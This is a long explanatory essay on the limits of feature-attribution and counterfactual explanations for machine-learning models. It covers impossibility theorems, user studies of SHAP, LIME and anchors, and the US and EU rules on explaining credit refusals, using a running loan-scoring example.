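Bilodeau and colleagues judge any such rule by its specificity, which is the probability of a correct answer when the model has the first behaviour, and its sensitivity, which is the probability of a correct answer when the model has the second. They calculate each for the model on which the rule does worst, because the applicant does not know which model the lender has. Always answering "lower" gives a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of 0%, and tossing a coin gives 50% for both. Each pair adds up to 100%, which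 is how the paper defines random guessing.

By the theorem, if an attribution method is complete and linear, no rule for reading its values can bring the sum above 100%. A method is linear here if, for a model that is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's value depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP with marginal values have both properties. The theorem does not cover LIME or the plain gradient, which are not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues leave SHAP with conditional values to future work.

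Three conditions have to hold:

- The feature has a continuous range of possible values around the input. This excludes the yes-or-no features of the original loan example.
- At least part of the reference lies outside the range that the question is about.
- The possible models include ones that have either behaviour within that range and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks of a common type, ReLU networks, meet this condition because their outputs consist of straight pieces.

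### How the proof works

The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but have the same attribution values. For the loan, let the reference be an application for £5,000, and let the question be about amounts between £9,000 and £11,000. The table shows how many points two models add for the size of the loan:

| Amount | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| £5,000 (reference) | 0 | 0 |
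| £9,000 | 5 | 7 |
| £10,000 (applicant) | 6 | 6 |
| £11,000 | 7 | 5 |

In both models, the score changes linearly between these amounts, and the models are otherwise the same. SHAP and Integrated Gradients give the loan amount a value of 6 in both, because it adds 6 more points to the applicant's score than to the reference's. But if the applicant asked for £9,000 instead, the score would fall by 1 point in the first model and rise by 1 point in the second.

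Any rule based only on the attribution values must treat the two models the same way. If it outputs "lower" with probability p, it is right with probability p for the first model and 1 − p for the second, so the two probabilities always sum to 1.

The general proof also uses models with a separate function for each feature. Linearity means that a feature's attribution value depends only on that feature's function. Completeness then makes the value equal to the function's output at the input minus the function's average output over the reference. Changing the function's slope outside the range in question changes that average, so the attribution can take any value while the model's behaviour near the input stays the same. For example, the first model's function could fall by 21 points between £5,000 and £9,000 and then rise by 1 point per £1,000 as before. The loan amount would then have a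 value of −20, but the answer to the applicant's question would not change.

Completeness and linearity can coexist, and this result is about methods that have both. Caraker and colleagues, whose own theorem is about rankings of correlated features, misreport it as a proof that "completeness and linearity cannot coexist".

### What the theorem does not rule out

A worst-case result does not rule out a rule that works well on most models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider an average over a very simple family of models, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from the standard normal distribution. They find that, under some conditions on the reference, the sign of the attribution value disagrees with the slope at x = 1 for between a quarter and a half of the models.

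When n = 2, and x averages 0 and x² averages 3/4 in the reference population, the attribution value at x = 1 is a/4 − 1, which is positive if a is above 4. The slope there is 2a − 1, which is positive if a is above 1/2. The signs disagree when a is between 1/2 and 4, so reading the attribution's sign as a direction is better than tossing a coin but still wrong for 31% of these models.

The plain gradient does better on questions about very small changes. In the loan example it is +1 for the first model and −1 for the second, which is the correct answer to the applicant's question in both cases. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always detect whether the output is sensitive to a feature within a small enough range, while complete and linear methods can fail however small the range is. For larger changes, the gradient can fail too.

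A value near zero is no safer to interpret than a value's sign. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results. The theorem for continuous features does not strictly apply here, because a trial either applies a criterion or drops it. The inference is still unsafe, because effects can also cancel out for yes-or-no features.

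### Experiments with trained networks

Training might produce only models simpler than the ones in the proof. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. Five of the datasets were tables about wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and shellfish, and three were collections of small images.

For each network, they took 20 test cases and asked whether raising or lowering a given feature would give the higher output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They found the true answers by running the network on 20 copies of each case with the feature moved up or down by up to 10% of its range. They then tried 40 cut-offs for turning attribution values into answers.

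SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad did much better on some tables, though not all. On images, every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tables can be quite simple, so that the slope at one point is a better guide to what happens nearby. Integrated Gradients generally did better when the reference set every feature to its minimum than when it set every feature to zero, but a user could not have known this in advance.

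The networks were small, and the image test put SHAP at a disadvantage because its image version hides whole groups of pixels, while the questions were about single pixels. The results on tabular data are stronger evidence that people should not use contributions to answer questions about sensitivity, even for ordinary trained networks.

### Running the model instead

Anyone who can run the model can answer such questions directly. To find out whether a set of features affects the output, they can try random values of those features within the range of interest and see whether the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse this simple test, which gives no false positives but can miss a real effect.

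Suppose that the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the features. The range has width δ, the effect to be detected has size ε, and p features may change together. The paper's formula for the chance of finding the effect with n runs is

1 − (1 − (2ε / Lδ)ᵖ)ⁿ

In their example, L is 1, the features change by up to 5% and the output changes by at least 1%, so 2ε/Lδ is 0.4. For one feature, five runs give a 92% chance of finding the effect. For ten features that may change together, reaching a 90% chance takes about 22,000 runs, and for twenty it takes more than 200 million. The formula underestimates the number of runs needed if the effect is largest at a corner of the range, because random values are then less likely to land near it. For ten features, the number needed could be about a thousand times as large.

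Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no other search can do much better for every model of this kind, so the number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Answering a question about one specific change takes far fewer runs. Running the model once on an application for £9,000 would tell the applicant what they wanted to know. But most applicants cannot run the lender's model, so they depend on the lender to do it for them or on whatever explanation they receive.

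### Informative explanations

Günther and colleagues ask a broader question than Bilodeau and colleagues, who ask whether an explanation can answer one particular question. They ask whether it allows any conclusion at all about how the model treats other inputs. They assume the reader already knows the prediction and a class of possible models, such as all decision trees with at most three levels. The reader can then discard every model in the class that does not fit the explanation.

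An explanation is informative if it narrows down the model's outputs on other inputs. More precisely, for a random sample of inputs, there must be some chance that the explanation rules out a set of outputs that was possible before. Ruling out some models isn't enough. For example, the gradient of a decision tree is zero almost everywhere, because the tree's output is constant within each leaf. A gradient of zero rules out trees that split exactly at the input, but moving such a split slightly gives a tree that is still possible and has the same outputs on the sample, so the gradient is uninformative.

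Marginal SHAP values are informative for the original loan model. Suppose a reader knows that the eight types of applicant are equally common but does not know the formula. The values 21.25, 21.25 and 3 sum to 45.5, so by completeness the average score is 86 − 45.5 = 40.5. The other seven scores then sum to 8 × 40.5 − 86 = 238. If scores cannot be negative, the lender can refuse at most four of the other seven types, since five refusals would need at least 250 points. From the prediction of 86 alone, the reader could not have ruled out that the lender refuses all seven. Günther and colleagues prove a general version of this result for models that are constant within each cell of a known grid.

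### SHAP values for deep and shallow trees

If decision trees can be arbitrarily deep and the features are continuous, SHAP values are uninformative for every tree and almost every input. The proof relies on the fact that an input's marginal SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with that input. When features are continuous, randomly drawn people almost never share an exact value with the applicant.

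We can therefore give each person in any finite sample a tiny leaf of their own, with any output we choose. If this changes the tree's average output, we can restore it by changing the output in some other region. The applicant's prediction and SHAP values stay the same, so they are consistent with every possible set of outputs for the sample.

A tree of limited depth may have no spare region for correcting the average. A tree with three levels of splits has at most eight leaves, and some samples need all eight to produce their outputs. If the resulting average differs from the one implied by the SHAP values, no tree of that depth can fit both the outputs and the SHAP values, so the SHAP values rule out a tree of that depth.

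SHAP values are uninformative about a model's behaviour even when we know that the model has no interactions, if each feature's curve can be a tree of unlimited depth. Each SHAP value then gives one point on a feature's curve, relative to the curve's average, but the curve can take any shape at other values of the feature.

Strong correlation between features can also make SHAP uninformative. Günther and colleagues consider two features that are always equal and a model that is constant on a known grid, with an average output of zero. Changing the model's outputs for combinations of feature values that never occur can produce the observed SHAP values without affecting any real person's prediction.

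### Anchors and counterfactuals

The results for the other forms of explanation follow the same pattern:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values (marginal) | trees of unlimited depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | trees of unlimited depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision 1 | – | trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | trees of unlimited depth, continuous functions | trees of limited depth |
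| Nearest counterfactual | – | trees of any depth, continuous functions |
| Gradient | smooth functions, even with limited slopes | functions whose slopes are limited and change at a limited rate |

An anchor with a precision of 1 guarantees the same decision throughout a region, so it rules out any model that decides differently anywhere in it. With a precision of 0.95, the exceptions can be anywhere in the region. A tree of unlimited depth can give any finite set of people in the region a different decision by placing them in leaves small enough to keep the precision at 0.95 or above. The usual anchor search does not guarantee a precision of 1, but a solver that finds minimal sufficient sets can.

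A counterfactual that isn't known to be the nearest shows the model's decision for only one altered input. The nearest counterfactual also shows that every closer input gets the original decision. Some searches return only the smallest change to a single feature that changes the decision. This isn't informative for complex models, because it covers only inputs that differ from the original in one feature, and a random sample of people with continuous features would almost never include such an input. Searches that minimise the number of changed features have the same problem.

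### Certainty and probability

Günther and colleagues prove that, for the complex classes above, any finite number of explanations is as uninformative about the model's behaviour as a single one. Changing a flexible model on a small part of the input space is enough to make it match each explanation, so its outputs on a random sample of other inputs can still be anything.

Overlapping anchors are an exception. Suppose one rule has a precision of 0.9, and a narrower rule covers half of its inputs with a precision of 0.8. The narrower rule's exceptions are 20% of that half, or 10% of the inputs the first rule covers. These are all of the first rule's exceptions, so the other half has none.

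Under this definition, an explanation is informative only if it lets a reader exclude some behaviour with certainty, which makes the negative results sound worse than they are. If an anchor for refusal has a precision of 0.95, the chance that ten random applicants who satisfy it would all get the loan is about one in ten trillion. The anchor still counts as uninformative because that outcome is possible, but a reader can learn from it that most such applicants will be refused. Similarly, SHAP values reveal the model's average output, which is usually close to the average over a large random sample. Günther and colleagues say they would like to extend their framework to conclusions that hold with high probability.

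Their results are more worrying for someone who cares about a particular case, such as an applicant deciding whether to act on a counterfactual, because a rule that holds for 95% of people may not hold for that applicant.

### What the reader knows about the model

Günther and colleagues define informativeness relative to a class of models, which represents what the reader knows about the model. If a lender uses a tree with only four levels, that tree belongs to both the class of shallow trees and the class of trees of unlimited depth. A developer who knows the tree's depth can draw conclusions from its SHAP values that an applicant who doesn't know it cannot. A trained model may therefore be simple enough to explain, but its simplicity only helps people who have reason to believe the model is simple.

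The limit also has to be fairly tight. One could rewrite an ensemble of 1,000 trees, each with ten levels, as a single tree with up to 10,000 levels. That tree could have 2^10,000 leaves, far more than any sample could use up, so knowing the limit would not help in practice.

Günther and colleagues recommend giving people information about the model alongside the explanation. Suppose a counterfactual changes an applicant's income and gets a score of 36, which is 14 points below the threshold for refusal. If the lender also guarantees that a £1,000 change in income never changes the score by more than 2 points, the applicant knows that the loan would be approved at any income within £7,000 of the suggested one, if nothing else changes. Without the guarantee, they know the outcome only for that exact income.

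Similar information makes a gradient useful. If the slope is 5 points per £1,000 borrowed, and changes by at most 1 for each £1,000 change in the loan, then borrowing £2,000 less must lower the score by between 8 and 12 points. The limit needs to hold only near the applicant's inputs, so a lender could report the gradient and the distance over which it stays stable.

Being informative is a minimum requirement. The definition does not specify what a reader can learn or how to work it out.

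Günther and colleagues consider explanations of this kind reasonable for exploring data or finding mistakes in code, where an occasional wrong conclusion may do little harm. They are concerned about high-risk uses, in which people expect to be able to rely on the explanation. Better presentation would not help in those cases, because it cannot add information that the explanation lacks. Their theorems cover tabular data, and they leave text and language models to later work.

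### Advice that changes suddenly

An applicant might want to use the signs of the attribution values as advice on which way to change each feature. It also seems fair that nearly identical applicants should get nearly identical explanations. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that for some models no attribution method can both give such advice and keep the explanations this similar.

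A method is recourse sensitive if its values point towards a change that would achieve the person's goal, whenever such a change is within reach. Only the direction matters, and if several directions would work, any of them is acceptable. A method is robust if its values change without jumps as the input changes.

Their simplest example is the model x², for a person who wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move x by at most 2. Someone at x = 1 has to increase x, because decreasing it by up to 2 never raises the output above its current value. Someone at x = −1 has to decrease x for the same reason. To give both people the right direction, the attribution value must be positive at 1 and negative at −1. If it changes without jumps, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction even though everyone in between could reach the goal. At x = 0, for example, moving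 by 2 either way raises the output by 4.

No method can have both properties for such a model. SmoothGrad's values change gradually, but its value for this model is 2x, which is 0 at x = 0 and so doesn't show which way to change x. Fokkema and colleagues also tested a program that accepts a profile picture if the person contrasts enough in brightness with the background. For one rejected picture, LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods each gave all the pixels nearly the same value. Making the whole picture lighter or darker does not change the contrast, so none of these explanations would have helped the person get a picture accepted.

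Counterfactuals always give a direction when one exists, but a small difference in the input can change which direction they give. Suppose each feature in the original loan model can take any value between 0 and 1, and distance is the sum of the changes. For an applicant with A = 0.99 and B = 1, the nearest approval comes from lowering A by just over 0.71, since lowering B instead would take a change of 0.714. For an applicant with A = 1 and B = 0.99, it comes from lowering B. The two applicants are almost identical, but the first learns that they should raise their income and the second that they should improve their payment record.

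Such conflicts can occur whenever some people need to move one way and others the opposite way. Fokkema and colleagues expect this of most models used in practice, including decision trees, neural networks and even linear models with one squared term. They would give up robustness first, because an explanation meant as advice has to be useful. An alternative is to report every direction that would work, in which case both applicants above would see nearly the same two options.

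No conflict arises if the approved region is convex, meaning that everyone on a straight line between two approved applicants is also approved. Each refused applicant then has a single nearest approved point, measured in a straight line, and that point moves gradually as the applicant's features change. The original loan model's approved region is not convex. With C = 1, the model approves applicants with A = 1 and B = 0.2, or with A = 0.2 and B = 1, who both score 46. It refuses an applicant halfway between them, at A = B = 0.6, who scores 50.8.

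The additive loan model meets the condition because its score is a weighted sum of the features. If its features could take any value between 0 and 1, the smallest change that would get the refused applicant approved would be to lower A, B and C together in the proportions 35, 35 and 6. These proportions match the attribution values, so for this model the attributions show the applicant the most direct way to get the loan.

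## How people use the explanations

Someone refused a loan might use an explanation to predict what the lender's model would do if their circumstances changed. A loan officer might use one to decide whether the refusal was a mistake. Researchers have tested both uses, and they also ask people whether they feel they understand the model. Good results on one of these measures don't guarantee good results on the others. Someone who can predict a model perfectly will repeat its mistakes if they use those predictions to decide who gets a loan, and someone who feels sure they understand the model may be bad at both tasks.

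### Predicting the model

In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students tried to predict the outputs of two models, one that classified people as earning more or less than $50,000 and one that classified released prisoners as likely or unlikely to be rearrested. For each model, they first saw ten predictions without explanations, then one explanation, then a second. After each stage, they predicted the model's output for ten new people and were told to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. Each student saw LIME explanations for one model and anchors for the other. A similar test used a system that answers questions about photographs.

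Each cell below gives the share of cases that the students answered, followed by the share of those answers that were correct:

| Task | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80%, 55% | 89%, 68% | 43%, 100% |
| Rearrest | 64%, 83% | 55%, 98% | 25%, 98% |
| First photograph | 40%, 62% | 72%, 58% | 32%, 93% |
| Second photograph | 31%, 68% | 54%, 76% | 27%, 99% |

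Students with anchors were almost always right when they answered, but they answered much less often than students with LIME. Multiplying how often students answered by how often those answers were right gives roughly the share of all cases they predicted correctly. For income, this is 61% with LIME and 43% with an anchor, and LIME's share is also higher on the other three tasks. But students with LIME were wrong about 28% of the people in the income task, while those with anchors made no mistakes. Anchors are therefore better for someone who would rather have no prediction than a wrong one. Students also worked faster with anchors, taking 13 seconds per prediction on the income task compared with 28.5 with LIME.

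After a second explanation, precision on income fell to 87% with anchors and rose to 90% with LIME. On rearrest, it fell to 73% with LIME and stayed at 96% with anchors. The study had only 26 students, so some of these changes are probably due to chance.

The number of answers was low because one anchor covers few cases. When Ribeiro and colleagues applied single anchors to test data by computer, each covered between 1.1% and 28.6% of cases on average, depending on the dataset and model. For one rearrest model, choosing ten anchors that overlapped as little as possible raised coverage from about 5% to about 50%.

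Anchors are accurate by design, but people often see explanations that describe the model less accurately. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, a study of 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree. Participants looked at wiggly curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. One short stretch of each curve contained a peak if the curve belonged to the first class and a valley if it belonged to the second. The rest of the curve had random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heatmap, like those attribution methods produce, highlighted the stretch the AI had used.

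The researchers made up the curves and the AI's rule, so they could control how correct the heatmap was. They shifted the highlighted stretch sideways so that it overlapped the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, and showed each participant only one level. Participants practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each one, and then predicted its answer for 20 more without feedback, where guessing would get half right.

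| Overlap with the true stretch | Average share of correct predictions | People who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold between 70% and 100%, below which further errors make no difference. A steady decline would produce similar results, because the group at 70% was already so close to guessing that it had little room to get worse. The statistical test ruled out a fall of ten percentage points between 70% and 55%, but a fall that large would have put people well below chance. All the groups had a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether a poor heatmap is worse than none.

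The averages combine very different individual results. With a fully correct heatmap, 23 of the 51 people got at least 80% of the predictions right, while many of the others were close to guessing. The heatmap showed participants where to look, but they had to work out for themselves that peaks and valleys were what mattered. Of the 23 who did well, only 12 described the rule correctly, while nine described a wrong rule and two reported no pattern. Some of them may have learned to recognise the right shapes without being able to put the rule into words.

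An experiment on house prices found no improvement in prediction. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, recruited 236 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and divided them into four groups. One group saw no explanations, one saw SHAP values and two saw counterfactuals, which described changes to a house that would lower the AI's predicted price by €50,000. One of these two groups saw a single new value for each feature, and the other saw a range of values.

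Participants first saw 20 houses with the AI's predictions and explanations, then 20 more with only the details of each house. They estimated what the AI would predict for the second 20, and no group did significantly better than any other.

The task was harder than the one Ribeiro and colleagues set. The students predicted one of a few possible answers and could decline to respond, whereas these participants had to estimate a price from ten features. They also saw the explanation for each house only after giving their estimate, so it could help only if they had learned something general from the earlier houses. In the heatmap experiment, people could see the explanation as they answered. These differences could explain why the results conflict, but none of the experiments varied them, so it is unclear which one matters.

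### Making better decisions

The same experiment tested whether explanations help people estimate a house's true price. In the first stage, participants saw the AI's prediction and the explanation before giving their own estimate. People who saw ranges made smaller errors than people who saw no explanation, by about 0.16 standard deviations. People who saw SHAP values or single-value counterfactuals also did slightly better, but not significantly. The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, so the data show only that ranges were better than no explanation, although Röber and colleagues describe ranges as clearly superior to the other explanations.

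In the last stage, participants chose for each of 30 houses whether to let the AI estimate the price or to do it themselves. Those who had seen ranges chose the AI more often than those who had seen no explanations, although this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features. People tended to make larger errors on their own, so relying on the AI usually helped. This could also explain the first result, because anyone who kept their estimate closer to the AI's would have improved, whether or not they had learned anything from the explanation. To distinguish learning from reliance, a study would need an AI that is sometimes badly wrong.

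In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to accept or reject loan applications, each described by eleven features. One group had no AI, and another saw an AI's prediction, confidence and overall accuracy. The other four groups each saw this information plus one type of explanation: three similar past applications, a bar chart of SHAP values, an anchor with its precision and coverage, or three counterfactuals from DiCE. After eight practice cases with feedback, everyone decided on eight more and earned a bonus of £0.12 for each correct answer.

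Cau and Spano expected SHAP values to improve accuracy the most, but the planned test showed no significant gain from them. They had set a strict significance level of 0.01 because they were testing several hypotheses, and the p-values were 0.035 for SHAP values and 0.015 for counterfactuals.

The cases were very difficult for people with little experience of lending. The AI was right on five of the eight, so someone who always followed it would have scored 62.5%. Averaging the published accuracy for each case gives 52%, just above the 50% expected from guessing. An explanation may help people more if they know enough about lending to notice when the AI's reasons are bad.

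Anchors didn't help in the loan study, although they had helped the students avoid mistakes. This is unsurprising, because the students had to predict the model's output, which an anchor directly describes. In the loan study, the right answer was what had actually happened to the application, and a rule under which the AI predicts "reject" at least 95% of the time is no evidence that rejecting the applicant is correct.

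In an exploratory analysis, Cau and Spano then looked separately at cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. They conclude that counterfactuals encouraged people to follow correct predictions, but their estimates seem to show that counterfactuals helped by making people more willing to reject wrong ones. If the analysis was coded in the usual way, the odds of a correct decision were about 2.4 times as high with counterfactuals when the AI was wrong, and almost unchanged when it was right. Explanations should ideally have this effect, but a new experiment is needed to test for it.

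The AI's stated confidence had a clearer effect than any of the explanations. High confidence multiplied the odds that people agreed with the AI by about 3.4. In one case the AI was confident and wrong, and 85% of participants agreed with it. Part of this effect may come from the applications, since those the AI is highly confident about may also look straightforward to people. Eight cases are too few to tell whether this is so.

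*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) studied people closer to the intended users. The 37 participants included five professional fraud analysts, and many of the others knew machine learning well. Together they reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets, covering card fraud, two kinds of credit risk, income and the health of pregnant women. For each case they saw the model's risk score and usually a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, with short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". They then decided whether the case was risky.

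The charts used eight versions of the Shapley value, which differed only in how they filled in the features treated as unknown. To keep everything else equal, the researchers trained neural networks to estimate all eight in the same way. None significantly improved accuracy over showing the score alone. How far the model's score was from the truth mattered much more than which explanation people saw.

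The study could have missed a moderate benefit or harm to accuracy from explanations. With the version that had the best result, the odds of a correct decision were 1.19 times those with no explanation, but the margin of error runs from roughly 0.8 to 1.7. The study included only five professionals, so it provides little evidence about how experts in particular use the charts.

### Feeling that one understands

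Participants in the fraud study also rated their confidence in each decision and said whether the explanation was clear. The table gives odds ratios, so a value above 1 means higher odds of a good result. The ratios for accuracy and confidence are relative to showing no explanation, and those for clarity are relative to the average explanation.

| Where the values of unknown features come from | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
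|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for every feature | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| The average of each feature | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Random values within fixed limits | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Real cases, copied together (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Real cases, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Similar real cases (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| A counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
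| Real cases with chosen model outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

Conditional values raised people's confidence the most but barely changed their accuracy. Counterfactual references and the average of each feature had similar effects. Sampling each feature separately produced the clearest explanations, even though it ignores all correlations between features and can create very unrealistic cases. People evidently either don't notice this or don't mind it when they read a chart.

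Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when it is wrong. The concern is reasonable, but higher confidence is not the same as automation bias. More direct evidence would be that people with explanations agreed more often with wrong scores, but the published results do not show whether they did.

They also tested whether the usual computed measures, such as how much the prediction changes when the top features are removed, could substitute for people's judgements. None of these measures was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence, although designers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to use.

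In the heatmap experiment, less accurate heatmaps reduced people's actual understanding much more than their sense of understanding. With a fully correct heatmap, 59% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked. This fell to 40% at 70% overlap and 37% at 55% overlap, but at both levels almost nobody could describe the rule and predictions were close to guessing. Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings were related to their actual performance only when the heatmap was fully correct, and then only weakly to moderately. People's sense of whether they understand an explanation therefore gives them little help in spotting a bad one.

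An explanation that is easier to understand can also be less useful. Participants in Cau and Spano's loan study found counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP values, even though counterfactuals came closer to improving their decisions. The students who tested anchors were better at judging which explanations helped them. Of the 26, 21 preferred anchors to LIME and 24 expected to be more precise with anchors. The other two wrongly expected to be more precise with LIME.

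How researchers ask about understanding also affects the answer. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026), Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues first had people rate how easy each feature in a dataset was to understand. They then trained one model on five features that were both informative and easy to understand, and another on the five most informative features. A fixed procedure turned both models' SHAP values into short texts. When people rated the texts one at a time, those with the easier features scored slightly but not significantly higher. When people had to choose between two texts, they chose the one with the easier features significantly more often than chance. A direct choice can reveal a preference too small to show up in separate ratings, but neither method tests whether the reader learned anything correct.

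### Short reasons for refusing credit

In all of these experiments, people reviewed cases or predicted a model's output on a screen. Refused loan applicants, by contrast, usually get a short notice and cannot explore the model. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal. Regulation B puts the act into practice, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official commentary on it. In that commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* sets no required number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

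The reasons a lender gives must describe factors it actually considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even one the applicant would find puzzling, such as the age of their car. Conditional Shapley values are a poor fit for this rule because they can assign a nonzero value to a feature that played no part in the score.

The notice does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary allows "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". In the loan example, a notice could just list income, payment history and length of residence. The applicant would have to guess the direction of each effect and would not learn its size. They also couldn't tell that length of residence made no difference to the refusal under the original loan model.

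This advice was still in the commentary in August 2026, after a major revision of Regulation B. The revision took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the US Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). One of the main changes was the removal of the test for policies that are neutral on their face but have unequal effects on protected groups, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

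The CFPB also withdrew a 2022 circular about credit refusals based on complex algorithms on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The law firm Krieg DeVault summarises the circular as telling lenders that they must give specific reasons even if their technology is too complicated to understand. Lenders must still give reasons, because that requirement comes from the act and the regulation, which have no exception for complicated models.

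### Choosing the reasons means choosing a reference

The commentary describes two acceptable ways for a lender with a credit scoring system to choose its reasons. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and picks the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below it. The average can come from all applicants or from those whose total score was at or just above the minimum for approval.

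These two methods use the same calculation but compare the applicant with different groups, either all applicants or those who were barely approved. In a scoring system that adds up separate points for each factor, the difference between an applicant's points for factor i and the group's average is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ). This is the marginal Shapley value for a linear model with that group as the reference population.

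The choice can change which reasons the applicant receives. In the additive loan model, score = 10 + 35A + 35B + 6C, the lender refuses applicants who score 50 or more, so it looks for factors on which the applicant has more points than average. Suppose that half of all applicants have a low income, one in ten has a recent missed payment and half have a short address history, all independently. The approved applicants closest to the threshold score 45. They have either a low income or a missed payment, and no short address history. Because missed payments are rare, 90% of this group have a low income.

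| Factor | Points above the average for all applicants | Points above the average for barely approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Low income (A) | 17.5 | 3.5 |
| Missed payment (B) | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| Short address history (C) | 3 | 6 |

A lender that gives two reasons would report the missed payment and low income under the first method, and the missed payment and short address history under the second. The second method leaves out low income because most people who barely get a loan also have a low income. Each pair is correct for its own comparison, and the commentary allows either. The applicant would not know which comparison the lender had made, because the commentary's advice on describing reasons does not include naming it.

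The official methods don't directly apply to the original loan model, because they need separate points for each factor and the model has 30 joint points. A lender could use marginal Shapley values instead. If all eight types of applicant are equally common, the values are 21.25, 21.25 and 3 when the reference is all applicants, and 25, 25 and 0 when it is the barely approved applicants, who score 36. The short address history, which is irrelevant to the refusal, gets 0 in the second case only because everyone in the barely approved group has one.

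The commentary also allows any other method that gives "substantially similar" results. It doesn't explain how to judge similarity for a model with joint effects, where neither official method gives an obvious result to compare against.

### Telling people how different data would change the result

European law points more towards counterfactuals. In its 2025 judgment in the Austrian credit case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), the Court of Justice considered a person's right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this right, because neither is concise and easy to understand. It suggested that telling the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result could be enough.

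For the refused applicant in the original loan example, such an explanation could be that the lender would have approved the loan without the missed payment or without the low income, but that a longer address history alone would not have been enough. This gives the applicant what they need to know about each single change, and a lender can produce it by running the model three times. Attribution values could not replace it, because they don't give the effect of changing one feature.

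The court did not prescribe a method, and its suggestion lets the lender choose which changes to describe. A lender could report one counterfactual, several, or the effect of each feature on the score. A company that says an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

US-style reasons and counterfactuals share several weaknesses. Barocas and colleagues, who gave the example of an applicant who resets their length of employment by taking a better-paid job, say that both highlight a few features and leave out the rest. They argue that both are useful only under assumptions that people easily overlook.

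One assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to something the applicant can do. A counterfactual makes this explicit by giving a target, while a principal reason leaves the applicant to work out both what to do and how much would be enough. Neither explanation shows whether the action would also change other features.

Another assumption is that the data alone can put features on a common scale. Like many of the distance formulas behind counterfactuals, the Regulation B methods rely on comparisons with other people, which don't show how hard a change would be for a particular person. Two applicants with the same income and the same missed payment would get the same reasons, even if one could easily earn more and the other couldn't because they were caring for a sick parent.

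Both kinds of explanation also leave out any effect a feature has beyond the decision at hand. Staying at the same address to build up a longer history could help an applicant get a loan but stop them from taking a job in another city. The lender's model has no information about the job, so even the best advice for getting the loan could leave the applicant worse off overall.

The remaining assumptions are about the model. Advice that takes a year to follow is useful only if the lender still uses a similar model by then. An applicant told to aim for an income of £45,000 will probably assume that £50,000 would be at least as good, which is true only if the score never gets worse as income rises. An explanation of a yes-or-no decision may also be misleading when the lender sets an interest rate as well. The smallest change that gets the applicant a loan might get them an expensive one, while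 a slightly larger change would have got them much better terms.

A lender could deal with some of these problems by learning more about each applicant, but Barocas and colleagues point out a paradox. These explanations are meant to respect people's freedom to make their own choices, yet to know which changes would suit someone, the lender would have to ask about their family, health and plans, an intrusion many applicants would not want. If it doesn't ask, it has to guess which reasons will be useful, and it keeps considerable power over what the applicant tries to change.
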